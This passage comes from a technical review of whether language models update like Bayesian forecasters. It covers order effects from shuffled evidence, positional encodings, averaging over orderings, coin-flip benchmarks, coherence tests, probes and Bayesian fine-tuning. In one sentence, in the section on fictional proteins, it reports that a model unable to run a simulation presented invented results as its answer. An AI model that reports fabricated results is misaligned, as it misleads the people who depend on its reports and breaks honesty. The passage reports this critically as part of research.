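Without seeds, the model settled into a stable distribution that was far less accurate than its ordinary answer, so a stable distribution is not necessarily the model's best prediction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the distribution stabilizes because the model conditions on its own recent answers. Such a feedback loop could preserve poor early answers as readily as good ones. Seeds restored the accuracy but, on this benchmark, increased calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Only fine-tuning improved both calibration error and log loss over the ordinary question,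 and it barely reduced accuracy.

The gains did not fully carry over to OLMo-3-7B. After fine-tuning with five seeds, its calibration error fell on all three benchmarks, but its log loss rose on all three, including from 1.15 to 1.75 on CommonsenseQA. For the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, tested without fine-tuning, five seeds raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 56.0% to 75.2%.

Repeated answering also doesn't test whether a model learns from evidence, the part of Bayesian inference that matters most for in-context learning. A model's own answers carry no information about the question, so its probabilities should stay fixed when it sees them. A forecaster that ignores everything in its context would therefore satisfy the self-consistency loss perfectly and pass every martingale check in this section.

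## Order-dependence and whether positional encodings explain it

Martingale tests check what a model generates for violations of exchangeability. A more direct test is to shuffle the evidence in the prompt, query the model again and measure how much its forecast changes. Language models often fail this test. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* attributes the failures to positional encodings and proposes judging a model by its average over orderings. But small transformers with the same kinds of encoding can be almost insensitive to order, and averaging a model's forecasts does not make them coherent.

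### Shuffling the evidence

Let $q_\pi$ be the forecast when the evidence appears in order $\pi$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q_\pi$ over orderings. The experimenter draws random orderings of the same evidence and reports either the variance of $q_\pi$ or its average distance from $\bar q$. Both measures are zero for a Bayesian forecaster who assumes independent flips of one coin.

The test takes little compute because it needs only one forecast per ordering and no rollouts. It also detects different faults from the martingale tests, as the exponential-smoothing and squared-odds forecasters showed.

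*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* reports this test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 200 shuffles at each sequence length. The variance of the forecast was 0.0102 after 20 flips and 0.00244 after 200, or standard deviations of about 10 and 5 percentage points.

A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior has a posterior variance for the coin's bias of at most 0.0109 after 20 flips and 0.0012 after 200. So with 200 flips, rearranging them changed GPT-4o mini's forecast by more than the Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about the coin. This is clear evidence against sense (a) but, like a martingale violation, only weak evidence against sense (b).

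### The argument from positional encodings

Attention by itself computes a weighted sum over tokens, so the result does not depend on their order. Transformers therefore usually include positional encodings, which make each token's contribution depend on its position. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, order effects follow from this design and are not in themselves evidence against Bayesian learning.

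The paper supports the argument with a bound on how much the forecast can vary. Suppose a sequence of *n* flips contains *h* heads, in a set of positions *I*, and the ordering affects the forecast only through a pooled summary of those positions:

$$u_\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in I} \mathrm{PE}(i).$$

Here PE(*i*) is the encoding of position *i*, a list of numbers. A random shuffle amounts to picking *h* of the *n* positions at random. The standard formula for sampling without replacement then gives the variance of the summary, and the standard deviation of the forecast's log odds is at most

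$$L\,\sigma \sqrt{\frac{h(n-h)}{n^2(n-1)}} \;\le\; \frac{L\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{n-1}},$$

where σ measures how widely the encodings spread around their mean and *L* is the most that the log odds can change per unit of change in the summary. For 15 heads in 50 flips, the bound is 0.065*L*σ. If *L* and σ stay fixed, four times as many flips roughly halve it. GPT-4o mini's standard deviation fell more slowly than that, by a factor of about two over a tenfold increase in flips. This doesn't contradict the bound, because *L* can differ between prompts.

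The second part of the argument concerns compression. A forecaster's total log loss in bits is the length of the file it could compress the flips into. The benchmark is the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor, which is exactly Bayesian under a Beta(½, ½) prior. After *t* flips with *h* heads, it forecasts heads with probability (*h* + ½)/(*t* + 1). If a model's forecast after *t* flips stays within a constant times $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ of the benchmark's, and never falls below a fixed fraction of it, then the model's total loss over *n* flips exceeds the benchmark's by at most a constant times $\sqrt n$, so the excess per flip shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

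Independent flips already arrive in random order, so averaging over orderings leaves the expected loss unchanged. If the condition holds for every ordering, the forecasts from any two orderings must be within twice the distance the condition allows. The theorem therefore assumes that order effects fade as the data accumulate. It does not show that a model can compress well despite large order effects.

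The paper's first version, from 2025, reported experiments on GPT-3 and claimed that the violations were of exact order (log *n*)/*n*, although its explicit formula gave only an upper limit. A 2026 revision replaced this claim with the $1/\sqrt n$ bound. In the latest version, the main theorem no longer assumes anything about transformers, and the bound only illustrates one possible source of order-dependence.

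The first version also stated that a predictor satisfies the martingale property if and only if shuffling leaves its forecasts unchanged. Neither direction holds, since exponential smoothing satisfies the martingale property but depends on order, and the squared-odds forecaster ignores order but violates the martingale property. The revision correctly proves only that a Bayesian model of exchangeable data has both properties.

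Another claim in the first version was that transformers minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[K(X \mid \pi)] = K(X) + I(X;\pi),$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data *X*, and *I* is the information that the ordering carries about them. This has the wrong sign, since knowing the ordering can only shorten the program, up to a constant.

### An ablation with a built-in answer

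To isolate the cause, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* compares small transformers that were trained on coin flips and differ only in their positional encoding. Learned and sinusoidal encodings add a vector to each token. Rotary encodings (RoPE) rotate the vectors that attention compares, and ALiBi reduces attention to distant tokens. The variances below are for sequences of 20 flips with ten heads. The last two columns give the excess loss, in bits per flip, over the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor on sequences of 200 flips, with 20 shuffles of each sequence.

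| Encoding | Variance across orderings | Average excess loss | Excess loss in worst ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00215 | 0.00805 |
| Learned | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00170 | 0.00491 |
| Sinusoidal | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00183 | 0.00655 |
| RoPE | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00192 | 0.00549 |
| ALiBi | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00210 | 0.00982 |

Without a positional encoding, the variance across orderings is only rounding error. This result was predictable without training any networks, because these networks pool information from the whole sequence before making a forecast and cannot distinguish one order from another without the encoding.

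The rows with encodings count against the argument. Even with ALiBi, the standard deviation across orderings is only about 0.2 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's variance at the same length was about 2,800 times larger, so positional encodings alone don't produce effects of that size. The models differ in many ways, but training data is an obvious candidate for explaining the gap, because the small transformers were trained only on sequences in which order carried no information.

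The worst-ordering column does not measure sensitivity to position either. The network without an encoding has a higher worst-case loss than three of the four networks with one. A sequence's total loss is the sum of the losses on the forecasts made after each flip, and reordering the sequence changes the running counts of heads and tails. Any forecaster that errs at some of those counts will do better on some orderings than on others, as the squared-odds forecaster does.

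### Order without positional encodings

Language models also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This mask is enough to make order matter, even without positional encodings. For example, if heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the first layer of a network could average the flips visible at each position. The averages are 1 and 0.5 for heads then tails, and 0 and 0.5 for tails then heads. If the second layer then averages these values at the last position, it gives 0.75 for heads then tails and 0.25 for tails then heads.

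With 15 heads in 50 flips, the same two layers produce 0.654 if all the heads come first and 0.053 if they all come last. Early flips count for more because they enter more of the running averages. The dispersion bound would wrongly give zero for this network, which has no positional encodings to vary. The bound assumes that order acts only through a pooled positional summary, so it excludes the effect of the running averages.

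With different weights, however, the same architecture can ignore order. The first layer's average at the last position is the share of heads, 0.3 in both cases, and the second layer could pass that on unchanged. A network with positional encodings can also learn weights that give them almost no influence on the forecast. The 2026 revision of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* is therefore wrong that transformers with position information necessarily violate order-invariance. Its bound is an upper limit, so it allows a variance of zero.

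Training data should largely determine whether a trained network depends on order. If the training sequences are exchangeable, the best possible predictor ignores order, and training penalizes order-dependence like any other error.

### Trained transformers that are nearly order-invariant

In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) measured how much a transformer's predictions depend on the order of the data in its prompt. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer with a causal mask and rotary encodings on logistic regression problems with eight inputs. Each prompt contained 20 example datasets of 50 points each, from which the network could infer the prior over tasks, followed by the dataset of interest, which had 20 points in the order test. They made ten shuffled versions of each of 60 prompts and compared the predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

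Shuffling the datasets produced an average divergence of 0.0002 between two orderings, and shuffling the points within them produced 0.0001. For forecasts near one half, these are differences of about 1 and 0.7 percentage points. The divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast was 0.005, or about 5 points. So the network was close to the optimum for its training distribution, which is sense (b), and order contributed little to its remaining error.

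This near-invariance was found on prompts like those in training. Zhu and colleagues also trained transformers to predict air temperatures from climate records, and compared their usual design with one that treats the example datasets as an unordered set. When the training and test data covered the same seasons, the usual design did better, with a log loss of −2.33 against −2.18 (lower is better, and log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). When they trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second, the loss rose to 7.13 for the usual design and −0.20 for the unordered one.

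They suggest that the set-based design relied less on patterns in order, or in the example datasets, that no longer held. But the usual design recovered to −0.39 when they gave it no example datasets. So dependence on the content of those datasets could explain much of the failure, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

The internals of much smaller networks show how a transformer can treat evidence symmetrically. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with sinusoidal encodings and 4,051 parameters each. The data were groups of three symbols in random order, one for a hidden cause's value and two for its effects. Given two symbols, the networks had to predict the third.

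After attention, the internal state was close to a plain average of the two symbols' contributions. On average, each symbol had 0.54 to 0.57 times the effect it had alone, whether it came first or second. Swapping the variables changed the predictions by no more than the networks' ordinary prediction error. But changing the value of the cause moved the prediction for an effect by 0.56, close to the correct 0.60, so the networks were using their input. This is more evidence for sense (b) in a setting where order carried no information.

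Larger pretrained models can show the same behavior after further training. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by participants in 160 psychology experiments. For each participant and target trial, they shuffled the earlier trials 50 times. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out of three objects. The experimenters had drawn the triplets independently, so order should not matter, and the variance of the fine-tuned models' predictions across orderings was close to zero. In a second experiment, 1,295 people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. The models' predictions for this experiment did depend on order.

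A model that uses order only where it is informative should show this contrast. But a model that judged each triplet on its own, ignoring the participant's earlier choices, would also produce the first result, zero variance. In the second experiment, shuffling the offers created sequences that the real procedure could never produce, so a strong reaction to them need not reflect correct use of the original order. The results support order-invariance on one task more firmly than they support Bayesian learning from the earlier trials.

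### Language models weighing textual evidence

Order effects are larger when language models judge written evidence. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) gave models 3,059 yes-or-no items, each with a set of text passages, and varied the order of the passages. The items came from fact-checking and question-answering benchmarks and a set of controls. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, which has the same lead author, includes the same test with 3 to 60 passages per item and two open models. One is Llama-3.1-8B. The other is listed as Qwen2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B depending on the version of the paper, although the results are identical.

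The experimenters divided the passages into six consecutive bands and shuffled only within each band. No passage could move from the beginning to the end, so full shuffles might have produced larger effects.

Order-dependence worsened predictions more for Qwen than for Llama. Averaging the forecasts from different orderings reduced log loss, compared with using a single ordering, by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.0098 for Llama (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The averaged forecast therefore gave the target label a probability about 11% higher than a typical single ordering did for Qwen, but only 1% higher for Llama. Both models use rotary encodings, so the presence of these encodings cannot explain the tenfold difference.

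Chlon and colleagues also derive a bound on the spread of the forecasts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|q_\pi - \bar q| \;\le\; \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}_i.$$

TV*ᵢ* is the sum, over all places, of the largest change in log odds that moving passage *i* by one place could cause. The factor of ¼ is there because a one-unit change in log odds changes a probability by at most about a quarter. If the effect of a one-place move falls off like 1/*t* at position *t*, the bound grows like log *n*. The bound levels off if the effect falls faster, and grows like a power of *n* if it falls more slowly. The theorem is therefore consistent with many patterns, and data are needed to determine which one holds.

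They report that the spread grows logarithmically with the number of passages, with fitted slopes of 0.377 for Qwen and 0.147 for Llama. But Qwen's slope implies an increase of more than 1.1 between 3 and 60 passages, and the spread, which they define as the average distance of a probability from its mean, cannot exceed 0.5. Qwen's fitted law therefore cannot hold over the whole range in those units. It is safer to conclude that order mattered, and that it mattered more for Qwen than for Llama.

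None of this refutes sense (b) for these models, because the position of a passage can be informative in ordinary text. Writers often put the most important material first, for example, and search engines rank their results.

### What averaging can repair

The proposed remedy is to average the forecast over *k* random orderings:

$$\bar q_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_{\pi_i}.$$

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* reports a test of this on 200 artificial classification tasks with eight examples each. The standard deviation fell in proportion to $k^{-0.498}$ on one type of task and $k^{-0.499}$ on the other. Statistics alone guarantees an exponent of −½ for independent shuffles, whatever the model, so the match is not evidence of Bayesian inference. (The first version wrongly gave $\sqrt k$ as the reduction in variance. The variance falls by a factor of *k*.)

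Averaging over orderings is also guaranteed to improve log loss on average, because the logarithm is concave, so only the size of the improvement is informative. It was modest on standard benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orderings of the examples reduced log loss from 1.542 to 1.495. Accuracy stayed near 43%, and calibration error fell only from 0.320 to 0.310. Most of the miscalibration on this task was therefore not due to the order of the examples.

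Whether "Bayesian in expectation" rescues sense (b) depends on what one averages. Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.9 under half of the orderings and 0.1 under the other half. For a fair coin, its average forecast is exactly right. Yet someone who uses a single ordering pays an expected log loss of 1.737 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for the correct forecast. Chlon and colleagues express the difference as a penalty *J*, which is never negative:

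$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q_\pi)] = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar q) + J.$$

*P* is the correct distribution. In the example, the first term on the right is zero and *J* is 0.737 bits. If a model's average *loss* is close to optimal, the left side is small, so *J* must be small too. Such a model approximately satisfies sense (b), but it is also close to Bayesian under most individual orderings. This is true of the small transformers in the ablation, so the phrase "not in realization" understates how close to Bayesian they are. If only the average *forecast* is close to optimal, the averaging procedure is the Bayesian predictor, and the model on its own may be far from Bayesian.

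For sense (a), averaging does not help even in principle. Under exponential smoothing from 0.5, the forecast after one head is 0.55. A second head would raise it to 0.595, while a tail would bring it to 0.5 once we average over the two orderings. The expected next forecast is

$$0.55 \times 0.595 + 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.55225,$$

so the averaged forecasts drift, although the original ones satisfied the martingale property. Averaging has exchanged one kind of incoherence for another. It leaves the squared-odds forecaster exactly as it was, since that forecaster never depended on order.

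The user of a language model normally sees one ordering. On the two types of classification task, the variance of GPT-4o mini's forecast across orderings was 0.018 and 0.037, or standard deviations of about 13 and 19 percentage points. To reduce the typical error from ordering to one percentage point, a user would have to average the forecasts from about 180 shuffles for the first type and 370 for the second.

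Disagreement between a few orderings can still serve as a warning, and Chlon and colleagues use it in a rule for when a model should decline to answer. In a test on 528 new items, the 95% interval for the rate of hallucinated answers was 0.0% to 0.7%, and the model declined 20.6% to 27.9% of the time. But the rule also needs a reference probability from an outside source, such as a database lookup or a calibrated checker. Shuffling also makes sense only when the order is known to be arbitrary. In a conversation, each message responds to earlier ones, so shuffling the transcript changes the evidence.

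## Comparing language models' updates with a known Bayesian answer

Comparing a model's forecasts with the correct Bayesian answer is a more demanding test than comparing them with each other, as martingale and shuffling tests do. The experimenter picks a problem whose posterior can be calculated with a formula or a simulation, gives the model the evidence one piece at a time, and measures how far its probabilities are from the Bayesian ones at each step.

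A model can miss the Bayesian answer in three ways. In log odds, Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the prior, so a model can start from the wrong prior or give the evidence too much or too little weight. Its answers can also be incoherent, meaning that they don't form a probability distribution. For example, it might give heads a probability of 0.70 in one chat and tails 0.45 in another, which no prior or weighting of evidence can produce because the two add up to more than 1.

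### One sequence, four forecasters

The sequence of flips is TTHTTHTTHT repeated ten times, followed by five heads. The table gives four forecasters' probabilities that the next flip is heads.

| Flips seen | Heads seen | Exact (uniform prior) | Wrong prior | Forgetful | Squared odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.330 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.308 | 0.367 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
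| 100 | 30 | 0.304 | 0.336 | 0.312 | 0.160 |
| 105 | 35 | 0.336 | 0.365 | 0.594 | 0.205 |

The forecaster with the wrong prior starts as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails. It updates correctly from there, so its distance from the exact forecast shrinks from 0.200 to 0.059 after 50 flips and 0.032 after 100.

The forgetful forecaster starts with the right prior but multiplies its counts of heads and tails by 0.9 before adding each new flip. It looks nearly perfect for a hundred flips because the heads are evenly spaced. Five heads in a row then raise its forecast to 0.594, while the exact forecast rises to 0.336. Its counts never total more than ten, so it ends up following the exponential-smoothing rule. On random flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, its forecast would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.1, however many flips it processed.

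The squared-odds forecaster also starts in the right place, but it moves away from the truth as evidence comes in and settles near 0.155.

So an error that shrinks suggests a wrong prior, and an error that lasts suggests a wrong weight. There is an exception. A forecaster that starts from the uniform prior and counts every flip as half a flip gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{h/2+1}{n/2+2} = \frac{h+2}{n+4}.$$

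This is exactly the Bayesian forecast under a prior worth two extra heads and two extra tails. We therefore can't tell from coin forecasts whether a model underweights all the evidence equally or has a stronger prior.

### A preference for heads

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2, Phi-2 and OLMoE. It rescaled each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" to add up to one, which removes one possible sign of incoherence before the comparison.

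The test of the models' starting point used 50 wordings along the lines of "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favored heads, some of them strongly. Word frequency may be part of the reason. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that the word was less common than "heads" in the text used to build their vocabularies.

They then told the models about the coin, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." Models without instruction training mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did a little better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Size made no clear difference within Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

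Demonstrations worked much better. Three example flips brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the coin's bias, and more flips helped further, although a gap remained after 100. The largest Pythia model used the flips somewhat less well than the smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the deviation comes from poor priors. This conclusion overrates the updates. For a reader who trusts it, a sentence stating the coin's bias is stronger evidence than a hundred flips. A model that ignores the sentence gives too little weight to evidence in its prompt, whatever its prior.

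Their own curve fitting raises a larger problem. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second, and fitted a forecaster with running counts α for heads and β for tails:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + 1[\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + 1[\text{tails}], \qquad P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

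With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with γ = 0.9 it is the forgetful forecaster. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Across all eight models, the best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. In the long run the counts add up to 1/(1−γ), so these models behaved as if their predictions used the equivalent of about 1.5 to 11 flips. At γ = 0.47, the latest flip gets more than half the weight.

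A prior can have little effect under such a rule. At the value fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, the initial counts keep only 0.2% of their weight after 50 flips. Some forgetting was reasonable because the coin's bias did change, but one change in a hundred flips does not justify a memory of only two flips. The close fit supports sense (c), but the fitted values count against sense (a), because a Bayesian who assumes a fixed bias never forgets earlier flips.

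How much attention Llama-3.1-8B gave to a stretch of flips was also almost uncorrelated with how good its estimate was. The size of the attention weights therefore doesn't measure how much weight evidence receives in a forecast.

### One flip per turn

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that evidence in a conversation arrives in pieces. The seven models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A system message told the model that a coin had an unknown bias. Each of 100 flips arrived in its own message, with "Noted." as a fixed reply in between. At each measurement, the user's message also gave the totals so far and asked the model to predict the next flip, answering only A or B. The coins had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of landing heads, and the models' predictions were compared with the exact Bayesian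 forecast under a uniform prior.

The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Larger models separated the three coins more clearly. Smaller models' forecasts tended to stay too close to the middle, while larger models' forecasts often moved toward 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast stayed moderate.

A preference for heads can't explain the larger models' error. Under any prior that acts like extra heads and tails added to the data, the forecast lies between the starting forecast and the observed share of heads. For the 25% coin, a heads-leaning prior would leave the forecast too high, but the overconfident models went too low. In the table above, their errors resemble those of the squared-odds forecaster. Samanta and colleagues accept that the models have the capability Gupta and colleagues found, but call the agreement with Bayes "highly circumstantial".

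The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the measurements differ. Gupta and colleagues had models finish a sentence about a flip, while BayesBench asked an instruction-tuned model to make a prediction. If a coin has landed heads in 75 of 100 flips, the best prediction is always heads. A high probability on the letter for heads may therefore reflect confidence that heads is the best answer, rather than a belief that the coin is nearly certain to land heads. If so, larger models would look more overconfident because they are better at choosing the best answer.

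Small models' forecasts near 0.5 are also ambiguous. To cancel any preference for a letter, Samanta and colleagues asked each question twice, with the meanings of A and B swapped, and averaged the results. A model that always answers A, whatever flips it is shown, therefore averages exactly 0.5. The researchers also measured letter preference separately, and a reader would need that measure to tell this case from real caution.

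One of their checks divided 100 coin flips into messages in different ways. The smallest Qwen model's average forecast error was 0.264 with one flip per message, 0.153 with ten, and 0.182 with all 100 in one message. A prior over the coin's bias should not depend on how the flips are grouped, so the check isolates an error in weighing evidence. The format made less difference for larger models, but they were still overconfident.

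A second BayesBench task separates inference about a latent variable from the forecast that depends on it. The model saw 50 movie ratings by one user, with the titles replaced by labels, and had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict how the user would rate another movie. The exact forecast is the average of the forecasts for the four types, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

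On a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 100 (complete disagreement), the distance from the Bayesian answer about the user's type fell from 61.4 for the smallest Llama model to 45.4 for the largest. For the rating, it rose from 28.1 to 53.0. The Bayesian reference used full rating distributions, while the prompt gave the models only averages. All the models had this disadvantage, so it does not explain why the largest inferred the type better than the smallest but predicted the rating worse.

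### Supplying the prior

An experimenter can prevent disputes about the prior by writing it into the prompt. Filbry, Melo and Gal did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* in October 2026 for models acting as scientific agents, after testing whether the models' probabilities were coherent.

The coherence test uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a film will score 95% or higher on a review site, and a 25% chance that it will score 90% or higher. The model should then be willing to buy a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if the first event happens, and to sell a ticket for $0.25 that pays $1 if the second happens. If the film scores 95% or higher, the two payouts cancel, and if it scores below 90%, neither ticket pays, so the model loses $0.05 either way. If the film scores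 from 90% to 94%, the model must pay out $1 and loses $1.05 in total.

Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from real forecasting questions about politics, technology and other subjects. Ten involved nested events like these, ten involved sets of probabilities that must add up correctly, and ten involved two wordings of the same event. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models violated the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of the 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B.

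This evidence concerns the minimum requirement of sense (a), that the numbers belong to some probability distribution. It supports coherence within a chat more than one stable set of beliefs behind all chats, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit, even if it would have answered differently had the later questions come first. The counts also don't measure how large the violations were, since any discrepancy makes a Dutch book possible. With 30 scenarios, a single violation is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 17%.

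For the updating test, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins. The prompt gave the prior, the distribution of every measurement for each protein, and the results so far, and the model had to return the posterior. One small case illustrates the error Gemma 4 31B made when it answered without written reasoning. Four proteins were equally likely beforehand, and the measurement was −1.4657. Under the distributions in the prompt, this result favors Xylocorein over Nebulase by about 29 to 1 and practically rules out the other two. Gemma correctly ruled out those two but gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, odds of only 1.8 to 1. In log odds, it moved about a sixth as far as it should have. The prior was uniform and stated in the prompt, so the error came entirely from giving the evidence too little weight.

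When the same model could reason in writing first, it calculated the densities one by one and returned the exact answer, 0.967 and 0.033. Across all 40 runs, the reasoning models stayed close to the exact posterior, with occasional arithmetic errors. Without reasoning, all five models Filbry and colleagues tested ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

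In a harder version of the task, the posterior has no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method but could not run one, and in the example that Filbry and colleagues examined, it reported invented results. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came within 0.015 of the correct probability for each of the four proteins.

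Current reasoning models are stronger than these, so failure at such calculations is weak evidence about what a model can do with time and tools. Success is also weak evidence about in-context learning. Even if a model can write out Bayes' rule and apply it to a prior and likelihoods in its context, its immediate next-token predictions may not follow the rule, and in these experiments they did not.

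### What counts as the model's belief

These experiments do not all measure the same thing.

| Measure | What the experimenter records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | A number the model writes, such as "70%" | Explicit calculation, or adjustment to fit earlier answers |
| Token probability | The network's probability for the next token, such as "heads" | Word frequency, letter preferences, choosing the likelier answer |
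| Probability read from activations | The output of a small predictor that takes the network's internal state as its input | The predictor's own training; the network may not use the information |

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probabilities read from models' activations with the models' own reports. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a game in which one player hides an identity. For each hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that estimates the fact from the network's activations. In four of five cases, the probes were more accurate than the models' reports.

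To study updating, they tracked how the odds between two possible values of a hidden fact, *z* and *z*′, changed after each observation. For an opponent's type, the change after move $a_t$ should be

$$\log\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(z)}{b_{t-1}(z')} = \log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)},$$

where $b_t$ is the belief after round *t* and $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that type *z* plays move *a*. The prior cancels. If one type plays A 80% of the time and another 40%, every A should double the odds of the first type, in round 2 as in round 20, whatever the model thought at the start.

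Early in the games, the updates read from activations correlated well with the correct ones, and for Llama 3.1 70B in the repeated games they were also about the right size. The correlation then fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two, and the updates became too small. This shrinkage is consistent with the slower-than-linear growth of evidence that Bigelow and colleagues fitted for personas.

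The probe could create part of this pattern. If the activations mainly encode the share of rounds in which the opponent played A, a linear readout will show shrinking updates, because each new move changes that share less and less. The correct log odds instead depend on counts, which are the share multiplied by the number of rounds. But the coherence of the models' own reports also declined over the rounds, so the probe is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

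The models also made poor use of the information the probes found. In about 95% of the repeated games, playing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play did. A forecast or an action can therefore be wrong even when a fairly accurate posterior is available inside the network.

### Training a model on a Bayesian's answers

Fine-tuning can bring a model's updates closer to the Bayesian answer. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined two versions of Gemma 2 9B that were fine-tuned to recommend flights and differed only in their training signal. In each of five rounds, the model is given three flights, recommends one, and is then told which one the user preferred. The latent task is the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops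 and price.

One version of the model was trained on the flights users preferred, and the other on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant. The assistant was sometimes wrong because a few rounds don't fully reveal a user's preferences. Even in the fifth round, it matched the user's choice only 81% of the time. On new users, the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices and about a third, or chance level, for the original model.

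Models learn better from the assistant's imperfect recommendations than from users' true choices. A user's choice is a noisy signal because it can depend on tastes that the earlier rounds haven't revealed, while the assistant's recommendation depends only on evidence that the model can see. By the log-loss argument, training on true choices should also lead to a Bayesian forecast of those choices, given enough data and capacity. The gap is therefore better read as slower learning than as learning toward the wrong target.

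Agreement on the recommendation doesn't show how the model arrives at it. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read beliefs about the user's tastes from the model's activations. The probes recovered these beliefs mainly from the middle layers, and were more accurate on the Bayesian-trained version. The researchers then overwrote those activations with a pattern typical of a particular kind of user, such as one who strongly dislikes high prices. The Bayesian-trained version switched or kept its recommendation as the exact assistant would have with 77% accuracy, giving the two kinds of case equal weight. The version trained on true choices reached 52%, close to chance.

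They also moved these patterns between the two models. Giving the Bayesian-trained model's patterns to the other model raised its accuracy from 52% to 61%, a little over a third of the gap between them. The reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained model's accuracy from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore explained part of the advantage, and the rest came from how the network turns beliefs into a choice. Both models were doing the same task, and the experiments did not test whether Bayesian training on flights improves updating about anything else.

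The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" refers to that last step, from belief to choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the decoded beliefs, calculated the expected value of each flight exactly, and picked the best. For the Bayesian-trained model, these picks agreed with the assistant in 86% of cases, two points more than the model's own choices did. For the version trained on true choices, the same calculation raised agreement from 69% to 78%. So the Bayesian-trained model loses little in turning beliefs into choices, and most of its remaining error appears to come from the beliefs themselves. But if the network holds better beliefs than a linear probe can extract, it loses more than two points at this step.

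The phrase also doesn't mean that the model's probabilities are right. On average, the model gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74, whereas the assistant's standard setting gave its own choice 0.46. The model had learned only from recommendations, which don't show how close the decision was. In this one task, the agreement in choices is evidence for sense (b), but the probabilities don't meet that standard.

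### When the model has a different prior

The experimenters chose the uniform prior in the coin experiments, and nothing in a language model's training makes it the right one. In ordinary text, "heads" may well follow the words "it landed on" 70% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 before any flips would be wrong about coins but possibly optimal for its training distribution. A mismatch with the experimenters' posterior is therefore little evidence against sense (b), unless the experimenters also controlled the training data.

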